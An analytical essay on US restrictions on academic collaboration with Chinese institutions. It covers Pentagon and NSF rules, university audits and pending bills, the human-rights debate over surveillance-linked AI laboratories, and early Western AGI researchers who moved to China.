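Suppose a computer science professor at an American state university studies how robots find their way through buildings. In 2024 and 2025 the professor published two papers with a former student who now works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and nobody objected at the time. In the autumn of 2026 the professor applies to the Pentagon for a new grant.

Before making an award, reviewers look back over the professor's last five years. They check where co-authors work against the lists in force on the day of the review, so both papers count even though Shanghai Jiao Tong was not listed when they were published. Under the matrix, reviewers cannot reject the application for co-authorship alone, but they must ask for "mitigation", meaning a step that reduces the risk. The programme concerned chooses the step, which could be extra reporting or a promise to end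 the tie.

If the proposal instead names the former student as a partner, the Pentagon cannot fund the project unless its assistant secretary for science and technology finds that an exception would serve American national security. The project also cannot use equipment from Shanghai Jiao Tong. These restrictions apply whether the research is military or civilian.

Third, the two could keep working together on something else, without Pentagon money. The ban does not cover this, because the matrix forbids only collaborations that the proposal itself identifies. But every new joint paper will need mitigation at the next application, and after the July update the University of Illinois advised its researchers to use extreme caution even with informal collaborations. Many professors would respond by cutting off contact.

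An honorary post in Shanghai would be riskier. The Pentagon counts unpaid and honorary appointments as affiliations, which call for mitigation for five years. If the post came with money or a title in exchange for something such as recruiting other researchers or keeping the arrangement secret, it could count as a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Participants in such programs are ineligible for Pentagon research funding.

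With an NSF grant, the professor would face slightly different rules. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a law firm's guide to the July letter, explains that senior staff on a grant may not hold a position at a restricted institution, take its research money, or work with its employees on the funded research. They must certify this when they apply. A false certification, even if reckless rather than deliberate, can lead to a lawsuit and damages under the False Claims Act. NSF's letter does not define "collaboration," so it is unclear whether sharing a dataset or adding a co-author to a finished paper would count. Steptoe advises universities to assume that either might, and to have central offices vet applications that professors used to prepare on their own.

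Michigan State advises that when a student does the work on campus and then moves to a new employer, the paper should give the university as the student's affiliation. If it gives the new employer instead, and that employer is on a list, the Pentagon will require mitigation.

Almost none of this would apply yet if the former student had gone to Tsinghua, but Moolenaar wants to change that. In early October he asked the Pentagon to add 58 universities, including Tsinghua, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to the list, according to a copy of the letter seen by AsiaOne (*Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*, 2026). The chief executives of Nvidia, Apple and AMD sit on the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school. If the Pentagon granted the whole request, the list would more than double, and the professor's old papers with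 a Tsinghua colleague would start to count from the day of the announcement.

In *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP gives mostly institutional grounds for its nominations. It nominates universities that China's defence industry administration helps to run or support, laboratories with a national defence designation, and academy institutes that it identifies as core defence partners. It also cites military research and purchases in an annex. A formal tie to the defence administration is much easier to document than misuse of an American grant, which makes the test practical, but a university can qualify without ever having mishandled a joint project.

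Moolenaar also asked for a ban on Pentagon-funded work by anyone funded by the China Scholarship Council, the government body that pays for many Chinese students to study abroad. This would extend the restrictions from partners in China to students and young researchers already in American laboratories.

### The Pentagon audits

In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with listed institutions and with successors to the Confucius Institutes, the language centres sponsored by the Chinese government. The universities had two weeks, until 31 August, to report their findings and any partnerships they had ended. Their eligibility for future federal research funding depended on doing so. The order went further than the ban on individual grants, because a student exchange that received no Pentagon money could now endanger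 a university's other projects.

Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins were among the 30 universities. Physics World noted that the Pentagon had not explained its choice, and that the administration was already in dispute with prominent universities, especially Harvard, over other matters. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, told the Associated Press that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. Hollingsworth (2026) reported in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* that Spreitzer said the council had helped draw up the first list and that most of its members had since moved away from partnerships with the institutions on it. Moolenaar responded in a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP (2026) that universities "repeatedly fail to follow basic research security guidelines"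 and should face consequences.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Spreitzer was talking about partnerships between institutions and the committee had counted papers. Two professors can keep publishing together for years after their universities have let a partnership agreement lapse.

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) counts more than 80 "termination-related actions" and says some were precautionary and concerned institutions that were not on the list. Moolenaar's statement the same day described these as more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern", a simpler description than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon praised seven universities, including Penn State and Virginia Tech, for going beyond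 what it required.

Eighty actions among 30 universities is an average of fewer than three each. The audits show that universities act quickly when their funding is threatened. Without a description of the ties, it is impossible to tell whether the universities closed a channel to a weapons programme or ended dormant exchange agreements. The low number is consistent with Spreitzer's claim that most formal partnerships had already ended, but also with the committee's suspicion that universities don't know about much of what their professors do.

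### The bills in Congress

The Pentagon's ban is partly law, but NSF adopted its own as a policy, which a later administration could drop. Other agencies have different rules. Moolenaar's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, introduced in the House in May 2026, would ban the use of research money from any federal agency to collaborate with entities on a government restricted list, or with people associated with them. A draft from that month allows case-by-case waivers. The Senate has a companion bill, and supporters also drafted the ban as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee (2026) published the amendment in June.

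On 19 October, Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass the act. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then has to start again. The act's most likely route is the defence bill, which Congress passes every year, usually in December, but that route is not certain to work. In September 2025 the House added the SAFE Research Act, which would have cut off scientists for past as well as current collaborations, to that year's defence bill. Negotiators left it out of the final text after universities and many scientists protested.

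The DETERRENT Act, another of the committee's priorities, would make universities disclose more of their foreign gifts and contracts. The House passed it by 241 votes to 169 in March 2025, and it faces the same deadline in the Senate.

### Lists of institutions or lists of subjects

Britain screens foreign researchers by subject. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, most foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive fields need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can apply for a visa. The fields include artificial intelligence and much of engineering and physics. Chinese citizens need a certificate, while Americans and EU citizens are exempt. Because the requirement depends on the field, it covers a Chinese roboticist whose university is on no American list but not a historian from Fudan. Applicants describe their planned research, and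 officials consider whether it could help a foreign weapons programme.

The professor's former student would therefore have to pass a British check to spend a year in a robotics laboratory in Edinburgh. The scheme controls entry to the country, so it would not apply if the two wrote their paper by email. Export law might apply to some of what they sent each other, but it largely exempts ordinary academic work intended for publication. The European Union's approach is even looser. In 2024 its governments agreed on a non-binding recommendation that universities assess the risks of each partnership, without singling out any country by name.

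The objection that American lists are too broad supports a test based on research subject. Fudan trains doctors and economists as well as chip designers, and a listing treats them all alike. After the July update, China's commerce ministry complained that Washington was overstretching the concept of national security. Beijing and American universities that want Chinese partners both have an interest in making this objection, but that doesn't make it wrong. If the danger is that radar research reaches the navy, a ban that also stops work on cancer screening blocks useful research and does very little to reduce that danger.

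The committee and its allies reply that somebody has to apply a narrower test, and that the people who had the job did it badly. An American grant officer cannot inspect a laboratory in Shanghai, and often the professor can't either. The professor also has an incentive to assume the work is harmless. Much AI research has both civilian and military uses, and a harmless project can become a military one after it is approved. A list is crude, but a busy university office can apply it in minutes and reach the same answer as any other office.

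The practical half of this reply is convincing, but the claim that case-by-case review failed has less support. The 1,400 papers show that reviewers and universities allowed a lot of collaboration, which is evidence of failure only if one already believes that most of it was harmful. Better evidence would be projects that passed review and then helped the Chinese armed forces in a way that reading the published papers would not have. Neither the committee's count nor the Pentagon's audit results provide such evidence.

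The lists also become less useful as they grow. When the Section 1286 list consisted mostly of military academies, professors could use it to identify partners that almost anyone would want to avoid, and hardly anyone lost a worthwhile project. The list now includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and may soon include Tsinghua. This comes close to a ban on working with China's best technical universities, and the list no longer helps grant officers distinguish a missile laboratory from a mathematics department.

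## The human rights case against working with surveillance-linked laboratories

The human rights case against working with surveillance-linked laboratories is that foreign researchers may help the Chinese authorities watch, detain and silence people inside China, above all the Uyghurs. This objection does not depend on China gaining an advantage over anyone, so a scientist who thinks talk of an AI race is overblown and sees no military danger in joint papers can still refuse to help the Chinese police. A researcher who adapts a method of following people through a crowd for the police in Xinjiang has helped to repress people, even if the method is ten years old and available in every country. The House Select Committee on the CCP also separates the human rights case from the security case. *Fox in the Henhouse*, its report on Pentagon-funded research, calls the ethics of what research makes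 possible "an equally urgent issue" beside security.

Human rights critics object to working with surveillance-linked laboratories, meaning those with documented ties to police, security agencies or makers of surveillance systems. These are not always the institutions that worry the Pentagon most. For example, critics often mention the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which is not on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. In The Wire China's *Jeff Stoff Glenn Tiffert on Why the U.S. Needs to Do Its Homework on Chinese Research Partners* (2022), the two analysts argue that the institute develops computer vision applications for the party-state, which uses them within China.

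Few people in this debate doubt that the repression is happening, but they disagree about how much foreign researchers have to do with it. The Spectator Australia's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025) describes how the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang pools the data that the authorities collect and flags "suspicious" people for detention. Surveillance of Uyghurs has also spread beyond the region. The China Project's *‘Automated racism’*, which summarises a 2019 New York Times investigation, reports that authorities in the central city of Sanmenxia checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a single month.

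### What the counts of joint papers contain

In the Financial Times article *Western AI researchers partnered with Chinese surveillance firms*, Murgia and Shepherd (2019) found at least nine papers that academics at prestigious American institutions had written with researchers at Chinese companies that sell surveillance technology to the state, or at Chinese institutions with military ties, such as the National University of Defense Technology. The papers covered subjects such as facial recognition and video surveillance. These examples are little evidence of how common such work was. The count also mixes the security case with the human rights case, because a military university is not necessarily involved in policing.

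Four of the American authors listed Google as an affiliation. Three of them said they had done the research entirely outside Google, or partly before they joined it. This is a stronger defense of Google than of the researchers. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory had also written papers with the military university. Microsoft told the news site Coda Story that its researchers "conduct fundamental research with leading scholars and experts from around the world". Helena Legarda, then at MERICS, told the same site that the methods could well be contributing to the crackdown in Xinjiang. Both statements can be true, since later products often depend on fundamental research.

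Strategy Risks, a company that sells intelligence on China, gives a much larger number in its December 2025 report, *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*. It says that the two institutions the report covers, Zhejiang Lab in eastern China and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that opposes authoritarian governments, paid for the research and summarised it in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

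NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reports that the two laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. News coverage often presents these as 3,000 papers that helped Chinese surveillance, but the figure measures international co-authorship on all subjects, and "overseas" includes more than Western countries. It does not show what share of the papers concerns surveillance.

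The examples vary in how closely they relate to surveillance. A 2024 paper by Zhejiang Lab and Carnegie Mellon University, with funding from the National Science Foundation and the US Navy, was about tracking many moving objects at once, which is plainly useful for watching crowds. SAIRI and several Western institutions produced QDTrack, which follows people or objects through a video. But the list also includes AlphaTracker, a tool for studying animal behaviour, and work with Stanford on medical imaging. Strategy Risks argues, no doubt correctly, that someone could extend these techniques to monitoring people.

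Most computer vision research can be linked to surveillance. Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 computer vision papers and 23,000 patents in a study for *Nature*. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about humans, according to Nature Asia (2025). They conclude that the whole field contributes to surveillance, and they criticise papers that refer to people as "objects". By that standard, almost any vision paper from a Chinese laboratory can easily be described as surveillance research, so describing it that way tells readers little about that particular laboratory.

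Strategy Risks places the risk in the laboratory's "structural embedding with state defense actors" rather than in the science, so the subject of a paper hardly matters to its argument. The argument then depends on the ties, which are stronger for SAIRI. SAIRI's partners include the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which handles technical surveillance and digital forensics for the police. In 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies under American sanctions over Xinjiang. Its director since 2020, Lu Jun, is a senior scientist from the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state conglomerate that built the Joint Operations Platform. Zhejiang Lab's links are less direct. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded it in 2017, and it works with CETC and six institutes of the armed forces. The partnership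 with CETC is a serious matter, but it does not establish that Zhejiang Lab worked on the platform.

Many of the papers acknowledge American grants. The Human Rights Foundation counts 13 acknowledgements of the National Science Foundation in SAIRI's work, and The Spectator Australia reports 106 across all the papers that Strategy Risks examined. An acknowledgement usually means that an American co-author had a grant, and the Human Rights Foundation says that Chinese laboratories rarely receive the money directly. The University of Bath had a more formal arrangement with Zhejiang Lab. Its CAMERA 2.0 programme, which had $13 million from the British research funder, listed the lab as an international partner and worked on recognising people by the way they walk.

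The sponsors also disagree slightly about what the collaborations did, and the evidence supports the Human Rights Foundation's more cautious wording. The foundation says in its announcement that the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses, while Strategy Risks says in a press release quoted by Fox News that they "facilitated" them.

MERICS used a narrower method. About 44 per cent of the European-Chinese AI papers in its collection, 16,386 in all, involved a Chinese institution that belonged to the military or had close ties to it. MERICS then searched for terms such as "biometrics" and "emotion recognition" and kept papers only if a Chinese co-author worked for the police or for an institution close to them. One example, a paper on detecting "negative mental states" from pulse readings, lists the Ministry of Public Security and the University of Lincoln as affiliations. Another, on spotting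 abnormal behaviour in surveillance video, involved a researcher at the University of Huddersfield and a university in Xi'an that runs joint laboratories with the ministry. A few papers like these make a better case than thousands chosen by partner alone, but some of them also have innocent uses. Several are about stopping people from fooling a face scanner with a photograph, which protects phone owners as well as police checkpoints.

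Purchasing records are firmer evidence of who supplies the police, because a contract identifies a buyer and a product, whereas "partners with" can mean anything from a shared laboratory to a signing ceremony. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) reports that the Washington research group C4ADS searched Chinese government contracts for 165 surveillance terms and flagged those that contained at least two. It flagged 368 in Xinjiang, and police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55. A local technology company had the most contracts, followed by the regional branch of China Mobile. The real number is probably higher, since sensitive contracts may never reach a public website. A prospective collaborator would learn more from finding a laboratory's name in these records than from most published lists of its partners.

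In October 2026, Strategy Risks accused the University of Wisconsin–Madison of helping China "tighten its surveillance machine". *University of Wisconsin Researchers ‘Helped China Tighten Its Surveillance Machine’* (Kredo, 2026), published by the conservative Washington Free Beacon, mentions a joint institute with Southeast University in Nanjing, joint research with a sanctioned defence conglomerate, and Tianlai, a radio astronomy project with telescopes in Xinjiang. Radio telescopes do not help the police find people to intern, though there may be other good reasons not to do astronomy in a region where the state is interning people.

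### How a vision method becomes a policing tool

Person re-identification means recognising the same person in images from different cameras. The cameras are often too far away to show a face, so the software relies on clothes, build and posture. According to MERICS, Huawei's video laboratory in Dublin works on re-identification and on recognising what people are doing.

The software begins by finding each pedestrian in the video and cutting out a small picture. A neural network turns that picture into a list of numbers, which serves as a description of the person's appearance. One common way to train the network uses three pictures at a time. Two of them, A and A′, show the same person on different cameras, and the third, B, shows somebody else. Training adjusts the network until

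d(A, A′) + m < d(A, B)

where d is the distance between two descriptions and m is a margin that the researchers choose. In other words, pictures of one person should end up closer together than pictures of two people, with some room to spare. To search for someone, the computer compares a description of that person with every description it has stored and shows the closest matches first. Researchers measure success by how often the right person comes out on top.

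The method works without knowing anyone's name, and it can find a lost child in an airport or count how many shoppers come back. To use it to follow particular people, a police force also needs access to the cameras, officers to act on the results, and a way to attach a name to a description, for example by matching a face at a station gate with an identity card photograph. It also needs a rule for deciding whom to follow. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that would class people as high risk for reasons such as posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, being out of steady work for over a year, or staying indoors for seven days or more. It is uncertain whether anyone will fully deploy the systems in such patents.

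At this stage, an engineer can also train a second classifier on the same cut-out pictures to give every passer-by an ethnic label as well as a description. The China Project reports that police in Shaanxi province wanted cameras that could distinguish "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes", and that almost two dozen Chinese police departments sought such technology from 2018.

A foreign co-author of a re-identification paper usually contributes only to the way the system describes a person's appearance. Improving that description reduces errors when the light changes or somebody takes off a coat. Greater accuracy protects innocent people from false matches in an ordinary criminal investigation, but it increases the harm done by a system that detains people for praying.

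### MIT and iFlytek

The best-known dispute over such a partnership concerned voice recognition. In June 2018 the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, one of China's leading companies in the field. Human Rights Watch had reported the year before that iFlytek supplied police in Xinjiang with technology to identify people by their voices. Criticism began within weeks, and Axios' *The devil's bargain for AI companies working in China* (2018) pointed to the company's ties with the surveillance state. Uyghur campaigners addressed the university directly in Save Uighur's *Ask MIT Not to Help China Kill Freedom*, which described the controls in Xinjiang and added, "our own MIT is helping China do this."

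MIT's agreement with iFlytek was weaker evidence for critics than it first appeared. iFlytek chose existing MIT projects in areas such as human-computer interaction and machine learning, and helped to pay for them. MIT said that the company got no special access to the work and no private data or code. In June 2019, a Reuters investigation of American universities' ties with iFlytek, carried by the Taipei Times (2019), found no evidence that any university had directly helped to create technology for the company or had intended its work for use in Xinjiang.

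By then, MIT had tightened its review of money from China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and had announced that it was cutting ties with the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. In October 2019 the American government put iFlytek on the Entity List over its alleged role in Xinjiang. MIT ended the collaboration in February 2020, after reviewing a proposed new project under the stricter rules, but did not say why. iFlytek said it was disappointed, while Michael Kratsios, the White House technology chief, praised MIT for "standing up for American values", as The Washington Times (2020) reported.

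MIT did not say why it ended the partnership with iFlytek. Human rights campaigning may have been the reason, but so may the sanctions or pressure from Washington. The university also said that it had no plans to return a gift from SenseTime, which was under the same American restrictions. Zulkayda Mamat, a graduate student of Uyghur descent who had criticised the partnership, welcomed its end and wanted MIT to re-examine all such projects. iFlytek had mainly gained the right to present itself as a partner of MIT, which is useful to a company with a reputation problem but hard to link to a detention in Xinjiang.

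### The paper on Uyghur faces

There is much less doubt about the subject of research on ethnicity classifiers. In 2018 an American journal published *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, a study by four professors in China and one at Curtin University in Australia. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) assembled a set of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces and found that a standard face-recognition method failed to tell the groups apart. Coda Story reports that they used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at a university in north-eastern China, and that a T-shaped region of the face was the most useful. Chinese government foundations paid for the work. The researchers wrote that face recognition had "great application potential in border control, customs check, and public security".

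The paper attracted little notice until May 2019, when the doctoral student Os Keyes posted its abstract on Twitter. The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, defended publishing it. He said that it had passed a stringent editorial process, that facial recognition could have good and bad effects, and that neither the editors nor the publisher, Wiley, supported malicious uses. James Leibold, who studies ethnic policy in China at La Trobe University in Australia, said there was "a significant possibility" that the research would harm minorities. He also doubted whether the students had understood what their photographs were for.

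Curtin investigated and asked Wiley in 2021 to retract the paper. The university's stated objection was procedural. It told Needham of Reuters that "Ethics approval should have been sought by the academic." The Curtin co-author, Wan-Quan Liu, did not immediately respond. In a 2022 notice, also titled *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition*, the journal recorded that Curtin had not known about Liu's part in the research, and that the authors had obtained ethics and consent approval elsewhere. The journal revised its warning to readers again in March 2024. The dispute was about missing paperwork and consent throughout, but even if every student had signed a form and every committee had approved, the software would still have sorted people by ethnicity for a state that was interning one of the groups.

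### When a researcher shares the blame

Complicity is a share of responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. Whether a researcher is complicit depends on what they contributed, what they knew, what they could have foreseen and how much prestige they lent. These factors may differ between a foreign professor who writes a general paper on tracking objects in video with a colleague at SAIRI and one who helps build a classifier for Uyghur faces.

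Police suppliers have thousands of tracking papers to choose from, so the tracking paper by itself probably changes nothing. The collaboration might matter more if the Chinese colleague learned from the professor how to make such a system reliable and then joined a supplier. It is not clear that the classifier contributed far more. When Coda Story wrote about the Wiley paper in 2019, most of China's billion-dollar facial recognition start-ups were already selling software to pick out Uyghurs, and Coda Story found no evidence that the police or the companies had applied the paper's results. Someone who considers only the difference each professor made might blame neither.

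That result is hard to accept, because a prison guard whom the authorities could easily have replaced has still guarded the prison. It seems better to also ask what the work was for. The classifier's whole purpose is to recognise minorities, so its co-author helped make the tool even if the police later bought another one. The tracking co-author made something general, and becomes involved in repression only through what other people do with it.

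A researcher who is deceived about a partner deserves much less blame than one who never asked. In September 2026 the British security service MI5 said that more than 100 academics with links to Britain had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the China General Technology Research Institute. Some of the work concerned AI, according to the Associated Press article *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026). Many of the academics may not have known the source of the money, but anyone who continues after such a warning can no longer plead ignorance.

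A partner's links to surveillance are often easier to discover. Imperial College London ran a facial recognition competition sponsored by DeepGlint, a Chinese company that advertised Uyghur recognition to police on its Chinese website. The organiser said that he had not known and would take no more of the company's money, and Imperial removed DeepGlint as a sponsor. Any colleague who read Chinese could have checked the website beforehand. The tracking paper's co-author could likewise have looked up SAIRI's police partner. The classifier paper's co-author may know nothing about the partner's customers, but cannot credibly claim not to know what a Uyghur classifier does.

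Foreseeability depends on what a careful person would have expected. Everyone who works on tracking can foresee that some police force will use it, and if that were enough for blame, nearly the whole field would be guilty. The risk becomes specific when the partner has a relationship with a police ministry, as SAIRI does. With the classifier, the risk was specific from the start, because its paper named public security as an application when human rights groups were already describing biometric surveillance in Xinjiang. One legitimate reason to record ethnicity in face research is to check whether a system makes more mistakes with some groups than others, but researchers can do that by measuring error rates, without building software that guesses who is a Uyghur.

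One human rights objection is that prominent foreign researchers lend prestige to surveillance research. In August 2018, China's main biometrics conference met in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. Three prominent US researchers gave keynote speeches: Anil Jain of Michigan State University, Gang Hua of Microsoft and Qiang Ji of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Papers at the conference came from the Xinjiang Police College, on finding "extreme religion" in images of text, and from the Ministry of Public Security, on stopping people from evading iris scans. None of the three speakers answered Coda Story's questions. Microsoft said it was not working with the Chinese government on surveillance, and Rensselaer said its staff regularly speak at international conferences.

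Critics object that the speakers' presence made the occasion look like any other scientific meeting, even if the police learned nothing they could not have read. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* similarly describes a "shocking normalization". By this reasoning, a famous professor with a harmless tracking paper may do more damage than an obscure one with a classifier, although publishing the classifier in a respected journal also makes the subject look respectable. Researchers can withdraw their prestige too, which gives them some leverage, at least over institutions that still care what foreigners think. Lorand Laskai, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Axios in 2018 that enough criticism might make Chinese institutions think twice about military-civil fusion, because universities such as Tsinghua want an international reputation.

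These considerations rule out work on the classifier, whoever the partner is. The case against the tracking paper is a matter of degree and depends largely on whether the laboratory supplies the police and whether the professor tried to find out. MERICS recommends checking both the partner and the research subject, which would flag the classifier and the Huddersfield paper but not most medical imaging research.

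### Police in democracies buy these tools too

Many researchers find it odd that complicity comes up only when the police are Chinese. In 2019 dozens of prominent AI researchers urged Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to American police, because it was less accurate for women and people of colour and threatened civil liberties. One of them, the data scientist Bernease Herman, called researchers "the first line of defense" in an interview for the Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China*.

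Herman's example also answers the objection well. People can oppose abusive surveillance in both countries, and the failings of American police are no reason to help Chinese police. But the circumstances differ, because the researchers could criticise Amazon in public and an American defendant can challenge a false match in court. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, told the Monitor that for AI scientists in China any debate about using facial recognition on minorities was "completely off limits". Partners in China may share a foreign colleague's misgivings but be unable to say so, which leaves the foreigner more responsible for asking.

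The objection has more force against an exclusive focus on universities. Selling a working system to the police contributes to surveillance far more directly than writing a paper that a supplier might one day read. The Associated Press (2025) described a farming family in China whose house the authorities had surrounded with more than a dozen cameras, and whose train tickets, purchases and phone calls went to the government through a network based on American technology. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026) lists cloud computing, chips, software, investment and research partnerships among the things American and allied companies have provided.

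Strategy Risks accuses Western ethics institutes of a double standard. It reviewed about 30 AI ethics centres and found that only two, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation told Fox News that financial ties often keep such organisations quiet. That may be true of some, but Stanford's institute spoke out even though its university worked with SAIRI.

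## The case made by researchers and companies that went to work in China

The first foreign researchers to move to China to work on AGI went in the 2000s, when most computer scientists avoided the subject and few governments took an interest in it. They went largely because Chinese universities would fund work that American ones neglected. Researchers who moved later, and American companies that opened laboratories in Beijing, gave many of the same reasons, but they also had to answer objections about the Communist Party, the army and the police.

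### The China Brain Project

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, left Utah State University for Wuhan University in 2006 and explained the move in an interview, *Hugo de Garis* (Nason, 2007). De Garis said that American universities took 40, 50 or even 60 per cent of their professors' grants for running costs, so they hired people who were good at raising money, and that China might offer better pay and less hunting for grants. Wuhan University had already refunded the $15,000 cost of shipping de Garis's library of several thousand books.

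De Garis soon moved to Xiamen University, on the south-east coast, to run the China Brain Project. Wood (2009) quotes the project's plan in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*. It provided for 20 people, four years (2008 to 2011) and 10.5 million yuan, then about $1.5 million. An American laboratory would have struggled to support a graduate student on the resulting budget of less than $20,000 per person per year, which also had to cover equipment.

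The team meant to build a robot's brain out of small neural networks, each with one simple job, such as recognising a face or lifting an arm. Imitating natural selection, a computer tested many versions of each network, kept those that did the job best, altered them slightly and tested again. Special chips made this fast. Engineers known as "brain architects" would then load the finished networks onto an ordinary computer and decide how to connect them. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009), the team's six-month report, describes a plan for 10,000 to 50,000 networks to control hundreds of behaviours in a two-legged robot. A staff of 20 would have had to add at least 500 networks each, and the method did not guarantee that the combined networks would be more intelligent than the individual ones.

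The plan appealed to national ambition. De Garis urged China to dominate the artificial brain industry, which he predicted would be the world's biggest by about 2030 because every family would want a robot that could mind the children and walk the dog.

But in the interview with Nason, de Garis criticised the Chinese government's censorship of books and the internet, and predicted that Western researchers would not come in large numbers until China had high salaries, free speech and democratic institutions. He thought this would take only 10 to 15 years, because dictatorships were disappearing around the world and China was getting rich quickly. Someone who expected China to be a democracy by 2022 had little reason to worry about strengthening a permanent dictatorship. The forecast was wrong, and researchers considering a post in China today cannot rely on a similar one.

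De Garis worried more about a war later this century between people who wanted to build machines vastly more intelligent than humans and people who wanted to stop them. He thought the war might kill billions. On that view, it matters much less which country builds the machines.

### Ben Goertzel and the need for foreign experts

Ben Goertzel, who ran the open-source AGI project OpenCog, joined the Xiamen laboratory as a visiting academic in 2009. He spent four weeks in China that summer, partly to find out whether de Garis's enthusiasm was justified, and gave his answer in *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009) on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben.

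Goertzel thought China had a real chance at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its economy was growing during a world recession, educated staff were cheap, and students worked long hours and knew a lot of mathematics. The central government could also move large sums quickly once it decided that a technology mattered. Chinese funders treated AGI like any other advanced technology, whereas people in the United States who proposed to build a thinking machine still met with suspicion after the "AI winters", periods when disappointed funders gave up on the field.

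China also had serious weaknesses. Its universities taught computer science with little of the neuroscience, psychology or philosophy that Goertzel thought AGI needed. It lacked a software industry where people could learn to manage complex projects flexibly. In many workplaces, junior staff did not feel free to point out a senior colleague's mistakes. Restrictions on travel and the internet isolated researchers, and most people in China could not open the blog where Goertzel was writing.

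Goertzel believed that foreign AGI experts could make up for these weaknesses, and that China might overtake every other country if it attracted enough of them. He thought they would be useful because they had experience of running research groups without much hierarchy, not because Chinese researchers lacked ideas. Their presence would also draw visitors from abroad and get Chinese students to conferences, and they could get away with disrupting a department's habits in ways that a Chinese colleague could not.

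The laboratory had just tried this on a small scale, with a three-week AGI summer school. Fewer students came than the organisers had hoped, and most were from Xiamen and other universities in Fujian province. The lectures introduced them to subjects missing from their degrees. Goertzel missed most of the practical week because he was discussing funding with university officials and showing them the laboratory's robot. He had first thought Chinese graduate students lacked creativity, but once he knew them better he decided they were only shy about sharing their ideas.

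Goertzel thought other foreigners might not come because salaries were low by international standards, spouses would struggle to find work, and some people would dislike the political system or fear for their careers. He predicted that if China failed to lead in AGI, it would be because it had not recruited and kept enough foreigners.

Goertzel's claim that China needs foreign experts has not held up well. Few Westerners came, yet Chinese developers now produce more notable AI models than those of any other country except the United States. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories mainly lack computing power, hiring foreign professors would not fix that. The claim holds up better if "foreign experts" includes Chinese scientists who trained abroad and came back. But the record suggests that China needs Western researchers much less than Goertzel thought, which weakens both the case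 for accepting a job there today and the charge that doing so is dangerous.

### Whether open code answers the fear of state control

Goertzel insisted that everything he and de Garis wrote in Xiamen should be open source, so that anyone could read, use and change it. The university had no objection. In The Multiverse According to Ben, he argued that this would stop the Chinese government from becoming the exclusive owner of an AGI, and that close links with researchers elsewhere would make the result the work of an international community. He thought *any* government might seize the first AGI for its own ends, so researchers had to guard against this wherever they worked. When a reader said they were scared of Chinese secrecy, Goertzel replied that he disliked aspects of the American government too.

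If the Xiamen project had succeeded, anyone could have downloaded the program, but running it on a large scale would have taken powerful computers, suitable data and engineers who understood why the code worked. Those engineers would have been in Xiamen, where the authorities could have put them to work for the state at once, while everybody else was still learning how to use the program. Open-source licences also generally let people keep private any changes they make for their own use, so the government could have had a better version built in secret without breaking any licence.

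Goertzel conceded that if more AGI research took place in China, more of the world's expertise would be there too, which would give the country a substantial lead even if all the code was open. He was not worried, because the young Chinese who would do most of the work impressed him with their modern, international outlook. But their outlook would matter only if they could act on it. A decade later, a 26-year-old at a large technology company in Beijing told the Los Angeles Times that people in China found association with the government "somehow more honorable". Some of her friends at Huawei had decided against leaving the company after Canada detained one of its executives at the US government's request. These anecdotes are too few to describe a generation, but they suggest that people can grow up with the internet and still be glad to work for the state.

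Open code makes it harder to keep a long lead, because competitors can copy the work. But it offers much less protection against repression at home, because a government can use software to identify dissidents just as well when others have it too.

Chinese companies have since adopted openness as a commercial strategy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that most leading Chinese laboratories publish details of their models, and that this helps them improve faster and win users worldwide. Goertzel expected openness to prevent any one nation from controlling AGI, but the commission thinks it could help China set the standards for everyone else.

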